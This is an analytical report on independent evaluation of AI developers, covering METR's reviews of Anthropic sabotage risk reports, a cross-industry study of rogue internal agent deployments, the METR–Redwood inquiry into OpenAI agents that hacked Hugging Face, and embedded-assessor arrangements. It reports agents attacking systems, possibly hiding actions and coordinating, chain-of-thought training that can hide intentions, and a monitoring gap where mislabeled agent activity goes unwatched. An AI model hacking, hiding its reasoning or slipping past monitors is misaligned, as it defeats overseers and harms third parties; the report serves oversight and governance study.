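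| Payment | No fee, under METR's policy | No fee, under METR's policy | No fee, under METR's policy | No fee, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| What the developer could redact | Confidential information, by informal understanding | Sensitive information; Anthropic could also veto the whole review | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
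| Who controlled the text | METR; Anthropic changed nothing | METR, subject to the veto; it rephrased one point | METR; the companies could not approve the text | The investigators, who edited emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback |

The terms on publication did not steadily improve. METR had the most control over its text in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It had less when it worked with OpenAI three months later, although OpenAI gave it far more raw evidence. This looks like a trade in which a company shows outsiders more but places tighter limits on what they can disclose.

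### One process for four developers

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked whether the AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR designed the process around companies instead of individual models and plans to repeat it periodically, so its deadlines don't have to depend on launch dates.

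Each company gave METR access to its best internal model and answered questions about how capable the model was, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report about the industry as a whole. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, but this one gave the companies no right to approve the public report.

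A company that approves facts before it has seen the public report will find it harder to identify and block those that support an embarrassing conclusion. This protection is only partial, because each company had already read its own private report and could probably guess what METR would conclude from it.

Until they approved the release of their information, companies could also leave without anyone announcing it. This is the weakest part of the arrangement, because the company with the most alarming results has the best reason to leave, and its departure would make the industry look safer than it is. METR does not report that any company withdrew, but a reader who sees four names cannot tell whether a fifth had started.

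METR disclosed its other concessions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good editing, provided the evaluator is just as strict with weak claims that flatter a company. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss to readers, since a regulator or customer would want to know which company monitors its agents worst, but four competitors might not have agreed to be ranked.

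The companies also had some details supporting METR's main points redacted. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this a subjective judgment. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which seems to describe the bargaining accurately.

Even so, the report's conclusion was unfavorable to the participants. METR found that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. The four companies had agreed to a process that did not let them remove such a finding from the report.

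### Two versions of the same review

Developers often improve their reports in response to critical reviews. Readers then get a better report, but they may not learn how weak the earlier one was.

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage report on 20 August 2025, and both sides revised their documents until late October. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR published the totals and said that Anthropic had addressed many of its points, but readers cannot see what happened to each missing issue.

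METR described one change to Anthropic's report in detail. As part of its checklist of assumptions, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which makes its chain of thought poor evidence of its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

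METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then arranged to interview staff who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched them. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. The method is good, but by the time of publication METR had managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistency.

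Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February 2026, received METR's criticisms on 25 February, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published a review of each version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and a separate document covers the March one. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier review because it is based on the report as METR originally received it.

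With both reviews, a reader can see how good Anthropic's case was before METR helped improve it. According to the March review, METR had removed two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one that had already been resolved in private correspondence. A reader can find each objection in the February review and check what Anthropic changed in response. If METR removed an objection but Anthropic's text had not changed, the reader could ask METR why it dropped it. Outsiders could not have asked that in 2025 because they did not know what the objections were.

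Readers can also see some of what happened in private. When Anthropic answered an objection with unpublished information, METR kept the objection in its list and marked it as resolved or less serious. For example, METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, and downgraded it to minor after Anthropic supplied more results from its scan of those tasks. METR added that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, although people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those. The public still has to take the scan results on trust, but can see that METR's downgrade depended on them.

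Sharing private information did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review, but the only change was that METR rephrased one minor point that would have revealed too much about how the new model's training differed from its predecessor's. Several unwelcome findings stayed in. For example, Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed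 up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

The veto was much less dangerous because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. If the review had not appeared, people would have noticed and drawn their own conclusions. Participants in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no veto over the public text, but they could leave without anyone knowing, so it is not obvious that the formal veto was the worse arrangement.

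METR again published two versions of its review when it assessed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section covered whether the company's models might automate research and development. The original review covers the report METR saw as of 27 April. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

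Reporting only that METR agrees the risk is very low would leave out an important qualification. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. And if Anthropic corrected the survey count and METR published only the updated review, the public record would no longer include the mistake. Though the mistake was small, readers would want to know about it when deciding how far to trust a company's next report.

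The paired reviews have two limits. METR wrote the updated ones before the final public reports existed, expecting Anthropic to make the changes it had indicated, and promised a further review if the published text differed in a way that affected its opinion. Readers also can't learn from the two versions what Anthropic and METR settled before the first draft that METR formally reviewed. In 2025, some METR staff had commented informally on even earlier drafts.

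Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026). When a review does take place, the developer doesn't have to agree with it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that its team largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and that the team preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. This is a good way to handle disagreement because readers can see both sides.

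### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and began a planned two days of work on its premises that evening.

They agreed to answer seven questions, about which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. Six of these closely resemble questions METR had already published for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question but also the one most likely to produce an answer that takes some blame off the model.

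The agreement left out several other questions from METR's published list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, and the investigators' evidence supported that. But the investigators could not look into related activity that OpenAI had described in a public talk, some of it from as early as May and some from after 13 July.

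The inquiry grew because the investigators kept finding they had too little data. A transcript here is the record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | They could not draw confident conclusions |
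| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study the messages | They understood the incident much better, but the transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total, most of them from a simple search of the kind the investigators had proposed | The records covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the agents' main message board |

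The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. During the third visit, the investigators took 100 new messages and could attribute 99 of them to agents in the enlarged collection of transcripts.

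If the inquiry had stopped after two days, it would have relied on data that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected and that left out most of what had happened. OpenAI may well have made that selection in good faith and in a hurry. The investigators had told OpenAI that they were willing to publish with the smaller collection as long as they could describe its gaps, and OpenAI at first chose that option. It later gathered the larger collection to address the limitations described in their second draft. The investigators' freedom to write that their data were incomplete therefore seems to have mattered a good deal, because OpenAI had to either supply the data or see that statement published.

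METR took no payment but used around $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The three investigators needed the credits because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than they could read themselves. At their request, OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although copies of that model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the model that made up the other 95 per cent or so, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

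OpenAI agreed from the start that the public report could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators chose which to keep and paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also gave feedback on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made edits in response. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication. Both reports came out on 26 August, OpenAI's at 37 pages and the investigators' at 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

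Critics said nobody should call this report independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, narrowed the questions, supplied the data and tools, and kept the power to redact the result. The investigators' access to the next incident would also depend on OpenAI's goodwill. These critics thought OpenAI got credit for inviting outsiders without submitting to real scrutiny. A few thought METR should have refused to take part once it was clear that the origins of the behaviour were off limits. Some wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators have, required by law if necessary.

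The investigators conceded much of this. They wrote that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They called their answers to the seven questions preliminary. They were confident that they had seen the great majority of the relevant activity but less confident in details that AI agents had summarised for them, and they said they had not checked the claims in OpenAI's own report. They stood by their substantive conclusions and thought the exercise had set an excellent precedent.

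The critics are right about the terms. Investigators who may not ask how a company's safeguards performed cannot clear the company, and OpenAI's right to redact was much too broad. But the critics go too far if they mean that readers learned nothing reliable. The investigators tested whether OpenAI's data were complete, found that they were not, and got better data. If OpenAI had wanted only an endorsement, it would have had little reason to invite them back twice. The inquiry could fairly be described as independent analysis of an agreed set of questions, with the company controlling disclosure.

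### Corrections, redactions and removals

A developer that asks for a change to a draft may want to correct a mistake, protect a secret, or get rid of a finding it dislikes. These call for different responses, and a published report can help readers to tell them apart. Suppose that an evaluator has written: "The model disobeyed its instructions in 12 of 40 tests, mostly when using an unreleased search tool." (The example is invented.)

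| The developer's request | What kind of change it is | What the published report could show |
|---|---|---|
| "One of the 12 is a duplicate, so it should be 11" | Correction of a fact | The new figure, with a note that the evaluator checked the records |
| "Please don't reveal the search tool" | Redaction of a secret | A marked gap where the tool was, with the reason |
| "Please leave out how often it disobeyed" | Removal of an unwelcome finding | The finding, if the evaluator can refuse; otherwise a statement that the developer required its removal |

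The second and third kinds overlap when a company may redact anything non-public. Nearly everything the investigators learned at OpenAI was non-public, including anything embarrassing. As the investigators describe the terms, OpenAI could have removed a result because it was unfavourable, which AEF-1 does not allow. The investigators assure readers that nothing important was removed without a note. This is evidence of how OpenAI behaved this time, but the same terms would not stop it from acting differently in future.

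Anthropic gave narrower grounds for redacting text from its own report on Claude Opus 4.6, namely that the text would directly increase the risk of misuse or was too commercially sensitive for any public benefit to justify publishing it. When a developer states its grounds like this, an outsider can judge whether a particular redaction fits them. METR did so in 2025 at Anthropic's request, comparing the redacted and unredacted versions. It reported on how much Anthropic had removed, whether the reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything missing was relevant to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information about how its models differed, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

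Marking each redaction where it occurs lets readers see which conclusions they cannot check. In the OpenAI report, for example, the investigators calculated that the records were missing 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the message board, but they believed this was too high and put the true figure at 3 to 4 per cent. METR says that the reasons for thinking it too high are redacted. A second method gave a similar answer, so the lower figure is probably sound, and readers who doubt it know which reasons to ask about.

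METR also puts a "redaction summary statement" at the front of its reports. In its reporting on OpenAI and in the *Frontier Risk Report*, it stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful, but readers can easily infer too much from it. A redacted detail can be unimportant to the conclusions METR drew but very important to a question it had agreed not to ask. The statement also does not cover changes of tone or claims that METR itself chose to leave out.

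Changes of emphasis are the hardest to classify. If a company asks an evaluator to replace "often" with "sometimes", it may be correcting an exaggeration or making an accurate finding sound milder, and readers can't tell which from the finished sentence. An appendix to the OpenAI report dates each exchange of drafts, including OpenAI's comments on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, but does not reproduce the comments. A list of the substantive requests, with the reason for each and the evaluator's response, would let readers judge whether the edits mostly fixed errors. If a request contained a secret, the evaluator could describe it in general terms.

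Even such a list would miss any objection that an evaluator decided not to raise for the sake of the relationship.

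## Does working inside the company weaken an evaluator's independence?

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices can see much more than those who test a model from outside, but they also spend their days among the people whose work they are judging. In an embedded assessment, the developer gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can examine and attack the systems that run, monitor and restrict the company's AI models, interview staff, and read incident reports, board minutes and logs of what AI agents did. They might also be able to sit in on meetings or read internal messages. Evaluators can check these sources against each other. For example, an engineer may tell them that nobody follows a written policy, and they may be able to confirm this in the logs.

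In the first pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported in March 2026 that this had turned up several new vulnerabilities. In one case, Anthropic monitored only activity labeled as coming from its coding software, Claude Code, so an agent whose activity had the wrong label could go unwatched. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In its account, METR doesn't mention any test of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, such as whether a person looked at it in time to prevent harm.

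This is good evidence that evaluators working inside a company can find flaws that outsiders would miss. But three weeks is hardly long enough for anyone to become attached to a company, so it is weak evidence about independence.

### The case for letting evaluators in

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Charnock and other researchers make the case for evaluators working inside the company. Some risks depend on how a company uses its models internally, including which tasks it gives them, what it permits them to do and how it monitors them. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate.

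Evaluators on site can also investigate surprises more easily. If they find an odd log entry, they can ask the engineer who built the system and then request more records, as METR and Redwood did during their inquiry at OpenAI. If an incident happens, they already know the systems and have legal agreements in place.

The paper also argues that embedding is safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, which a thief could use to reach the model. On site, the developer can supply the laptops, record what evaluators open and stop them from taking copies away, so it can show them more. American courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where one side's experts may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer.

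But the same controls can weaken an evaluator's independence. A company that supplies evaluators' laptops and screens their notes may be able to see which leads they are following. According to the paper, too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine an assessment. An agreement therefore needs to limit what the developer may do with its security logs, for example by keeping them away from the teams under assessment.

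*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends the following terms.

- **Access:** Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They should get anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.
- **Duration:** Assessment should be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't yet possible, periodic reviews of flexible length should fill the gap.
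- **Reporting:** Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and control the text. The developer should be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
- **Escalation:** A named senior employee should have to respond to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody inside the company deals with them.

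The recommended continuous assessment would also help independence, because a company that hosts evaluators permanently can't time their visits for when it expects good news, as it could with one-off reviews, and has less chance to prepare for their arrival. But continuous assessment gives evaluators the most time to become part of the company. The paper's evidence that embedding works comes from two engagements, both too short to show how evaluators behave after a year.

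### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

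Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but METR got the broadest access. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and that Anthropic was setting up three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

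On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its job seems closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

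Two of the evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives further details of both arrangements. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but much of the article's criticism rests on the evaluators' own announcements.

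| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Roughly what internal risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
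| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask to redact non-public information, and Transluce may publish no results about internal-only models |

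Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed.

Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds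 Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was backing away from its pledge.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of Transluce's terms. Evaluators work inside a company largely to examine models and practices that the public cannot reach, and here the public will learn nothing specific about those models. Transluce got some useful protections in return. It can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints to that committee. The committee can act on findings that the public never sees, but it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether it has.

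### The dispute over publishing findings

Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that tensions over publication already threatened the independence of embedded evaluations. A few days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about leaks of trade secrets. The public reports of this dispute go back to that Reuters exclusive, which is probably also the report that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

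In its follow-up on 15 October, Reuters quoted one unnamed person who said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Another, who knew about the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators, said the two sides clashed because information a company considers vital intellectual property can also matter for judging risk. Readers can't check these accounts, but the agreements that followed fit them, since both companies kept rights to redact, and Anthropic still requires approval from its first-tier evaluators.

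METR published its proposed conditions on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced the next day that it could not veto METR's findings. It may have decided this earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that publicity changed its mind.

The companies have reasonable worries about trade secrets, and perhaps about lawsuits. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a similar order could expose an evaluator's report. While assessment is voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in also takes on risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. These are good reasons for narrow redactions and for agreed rules on what to do if a court demands documents, but they don't justify a right to remove any non-public information, which OpenAI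 had in the Hugging Face inquiry.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to get in. But the agreement should set a deadline, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by taking a long time to fix the problem. The report should still describe the problem as the evaluators found it, which METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's reports did.

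### Familiarity, goodwill and frightened staff

Evaluators who have worked beside an engineering team for a year may find it harder to write that the team was careless. They may also, without noticing, come to share the team's view of which dangers are realistic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that working closely with a company for a long time could threaten an evaluator's independence.

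Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which exposes it to capture, where evaluators come to serve the interests of the companies they evaluate. They see the growing tendency to treat independent evaluators as "embedded" assessors as an early sign of this. They also argue that evaluation on the companies' terms has a narrower purpose, because it addresses developers' questions and neglects those of the organisations that use AI and the people it affects.

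Critics are right that embedded evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, although remote evaluators do too. Embedded evaluators have more to lose, because an evaluator that loses its place also loses months of accumulated knowledge about the company's systems. Critics are also right that the work is narrow. A hospital can't use METR's work at Anthropic to determine whether an AI product is safe on its wards. That is a reason to pay for other kinds of evaluation as well, but it doesn't make METR's work less useful for judging Anthropic.

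Having evaluators on site can also change how staff behave. Some employees may tell an evaluator in casual conversation what they would never put in a formal answer, including worries they haven't raised with their managers. Others may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators can't access.

Some weeks before OpenAI announced its four agreements, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed them, but employees who suspect that Balesni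 is right have a reason to keep quiet.

Apollo's terms may add to that caution. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. These arrangements may help assessors confirm a rumour, but they won't reassure an employee who wants to report a concern without the company knowing. Anthropic's policy of encouraging staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues is much better, if employees believe it.

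### What resident inspectors have that AI evaluators lack

Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Other American industries also have on-site inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear plant, and meat plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

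The comparison with bank examiners and slaughterhouse inspectors is accurate about desks and daily access, but METR has less power than they do. A bank can't remove its examiners for writing a report it dislikes, and a slaughterhouse has to stop work if its inspector leaves. If METR left Anthropic, Anthropic could keep training models. METR's main recourse would be to say publicly that it had left and why, which might embarrass the company but wouldn't force it to stop.

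OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff has a closer parallel in international nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a country's consent for each inspector it sends there, a requirement meant partly to protect industrial secrets. But if a country obstructs the agency's work by repeatedly refusing inspectors, the director general can take the matter to the agency's governing board. A right to reject individuals is less dangerous when someone other than the party holding it can question how it is used.

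Familiarity with a company can make inspectors lenient even when they have legal power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to review its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff were often too deferential to the banks. Inspectors who are permanently on site can also miss serious problems. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors while acid ate deep into the steel lid of its reactor. Workers discovered the damage in 2002. This was mainly a failure to gather and act on information, and does not by itself show that the inspectors had grown lenient.

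### Rotation, cooling-off periods and outside review

Regulators use several rules to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect. One is rotation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has traditionally limited a resident inspector's time at one plant to seven years. Another is a cooling-off period, which restricts where people may work after they leave. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

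Research on other kinds of inspection gives some support for rotating evaluators. In a 2016 paper, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, but less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer. The study did not assign auditors at random, so other differences may explain part of these patterns. Taken at face value, the patterns suggest that an organisation should replace familiar evaluators with equally skilled ones, which is difficult in a small field.

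The more often evaluators rotate, the more expertise is lost, because each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. If that takes two months (an invented figure), it uses about 8 per cent of a two-year posting, 17 per cent of a one-year posting and 33 per cent of a six-month posting. A team can reduce the disruption by replacing its members one at a time. If six evaluators serve staggered two-year postings, one leaves every four months, so at least five of the six always know the systems.

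The evidence for cooling-off periods is less encouraging. In a 2014 paper, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, but the researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. This doesn't prove that such hopes never matter, and AI companies may offer evaluators much bigger pay rises than banks offer examiners. But a one-year cooling-off period would only delay an evaluator's move to a better-paid job.

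Cooling-off periods can also stop evaluators from taking one AI developer's secrets to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that an evaluator under strict rules might pose less of this risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. OpenAI lists cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols for embedded assessments. But a restriction covering every major AI company would rule out most of an evaluator's obvious next jobs, and some good candidates would refuse the work. Evaluators could instead wait longer before joining the developer they assessed than before joining its competitors, which would make the restriction strictest where the threat to independence is greatest.

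Where rotation isn't practical, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings. These reviewers have no friends on the engineering team and can ask why a serious concern in an early draft became a minor one. They need to see the evidence to do this properly, so the developer has to let them read at least some confidential material. If they see only a polished draft, they can correct its reasoning but won't know what the embedded team left out.

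An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports independent checking as part of a wider reform. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a new system for auditing pollution from industrial plants. It assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. Auditors then reported pollution more truthfully, and the plants reduced their emissions. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much the repeated measurements achieved on their own.

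A METR reviewer who has never visited Anthropic may feel no personal loyalty to its staff, but still works for an organisation that wants to keep its access to the company. A second organisation would be better placed to challenge METR's findings, just as federal supervisors are better placed to challenge state supervisors, as long as Anthropic can't choose a more lenient organisation.

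## Which safeguards carry over from budgets and statistics to AI evaluation?

Researchers who propose rules for AI evaluators have usually borrowed them from other fields. Kalkar and colleagues draw on financial auditing, forensic science and the reviews that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed insurers, product-testing laboratories, the UN's climate panel and NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. The Royal Statistical Society's AI task force comes closer to official statistics. According to Flynn's *AI Reg Needs Statistics* (2026), it wants regulators to build up their own statistical skills and to have the power to require evidence about high-risk AI. But its recommendations are mostly about measuring AI well, with little about keeping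 the people who measure it independent.

Applying the safeguards of budget watchdogs and statistical offices to AI is therefore an argument by analogy. Unless a named source proposes them, the AI versions below are extrapolations from how those bodies work, and some may fail in practice.

### A right to information, and published refusals

The OBR has a legal right to government information. An equivalent law for AI would require developers to give qualified evaluators what they reasonably need and to have the staff who understand it explain it. A developer could then no longer narrow a test by withholding, for example, the version of a model without safeguards.

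Such a law would have to cover whoever holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide records that were credible, complete and on time. A hospital that uses a commercial AI model would have the same difficulty answering questions about the model's training, so the law would have to cover the developer too. The main drawback is the security risk, because every evaluator who holds a company's secrets could leak them.

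Without such a law, an evaluator can still make its requests in writing and publish the refusals. A hypothetical entry might read: "We asked on 3 March which virology topics the developer had removed from its training data. It declined on 9 March, citing security. We therefore could not test whether the removal worked." Readers would learn which part of the test is missing, and the developer would have to give a reason that others can question.

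A developer can also avoid an open refusal by giving a vague answer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for the pace of AI development, proposes an independent body that would check developers' answers to three questions against published requirements, such as a named person, a date and a number. The body would then publish which replies count as answers, and why. An evaluator could similarly mark each reply as complete, partial or too vague to use.

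Publishing refusals has two drawbacks. A request can reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unreleased tool, so the evaluator would sometimes have to describe the request in general terms. A developer that expects embarrassment may also decline the whole evaluation.

### A contact log and public consultation

A contact log for AI evaluation would list every exchange that could affect a test's question, tasks, settings, scoring or threshold. Unlike the OBR's log, which leaves out most meetings with officials, it should cover technical staff, since engineers are the most likely to persuade an evaluator to drop a task. It should also state what the developer asked for, with entries such as "developer asked us to drop the questions on equipment" rather than "meeting about the biology test", so that readers know what to look for in the final design.

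The log would make it harder for a developer to secretly suggest settings, exclusions and thresholds. Keeping it would take staff time, which is scarce when an evaluation lasts a week. The log could also endanger employees who tell evaluators about problems in confidence. An evaluator should leave those conversations out and say publicly that it does.

Statistical offices also consult a wide range of users and publish their decisions. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) lists relevance to policy and independence from undue influence as equal principles, so listening to users need not conflict with independence. An AI evaluator could publish its general method and invite comments from developers, biologists, other evaluators and the organisations that use AI, then say which suggestions it accepted. The developer would no longer be the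 only expert consulted, so if it called a risk far-fetched, a biologist with no stake in the company could disagree.

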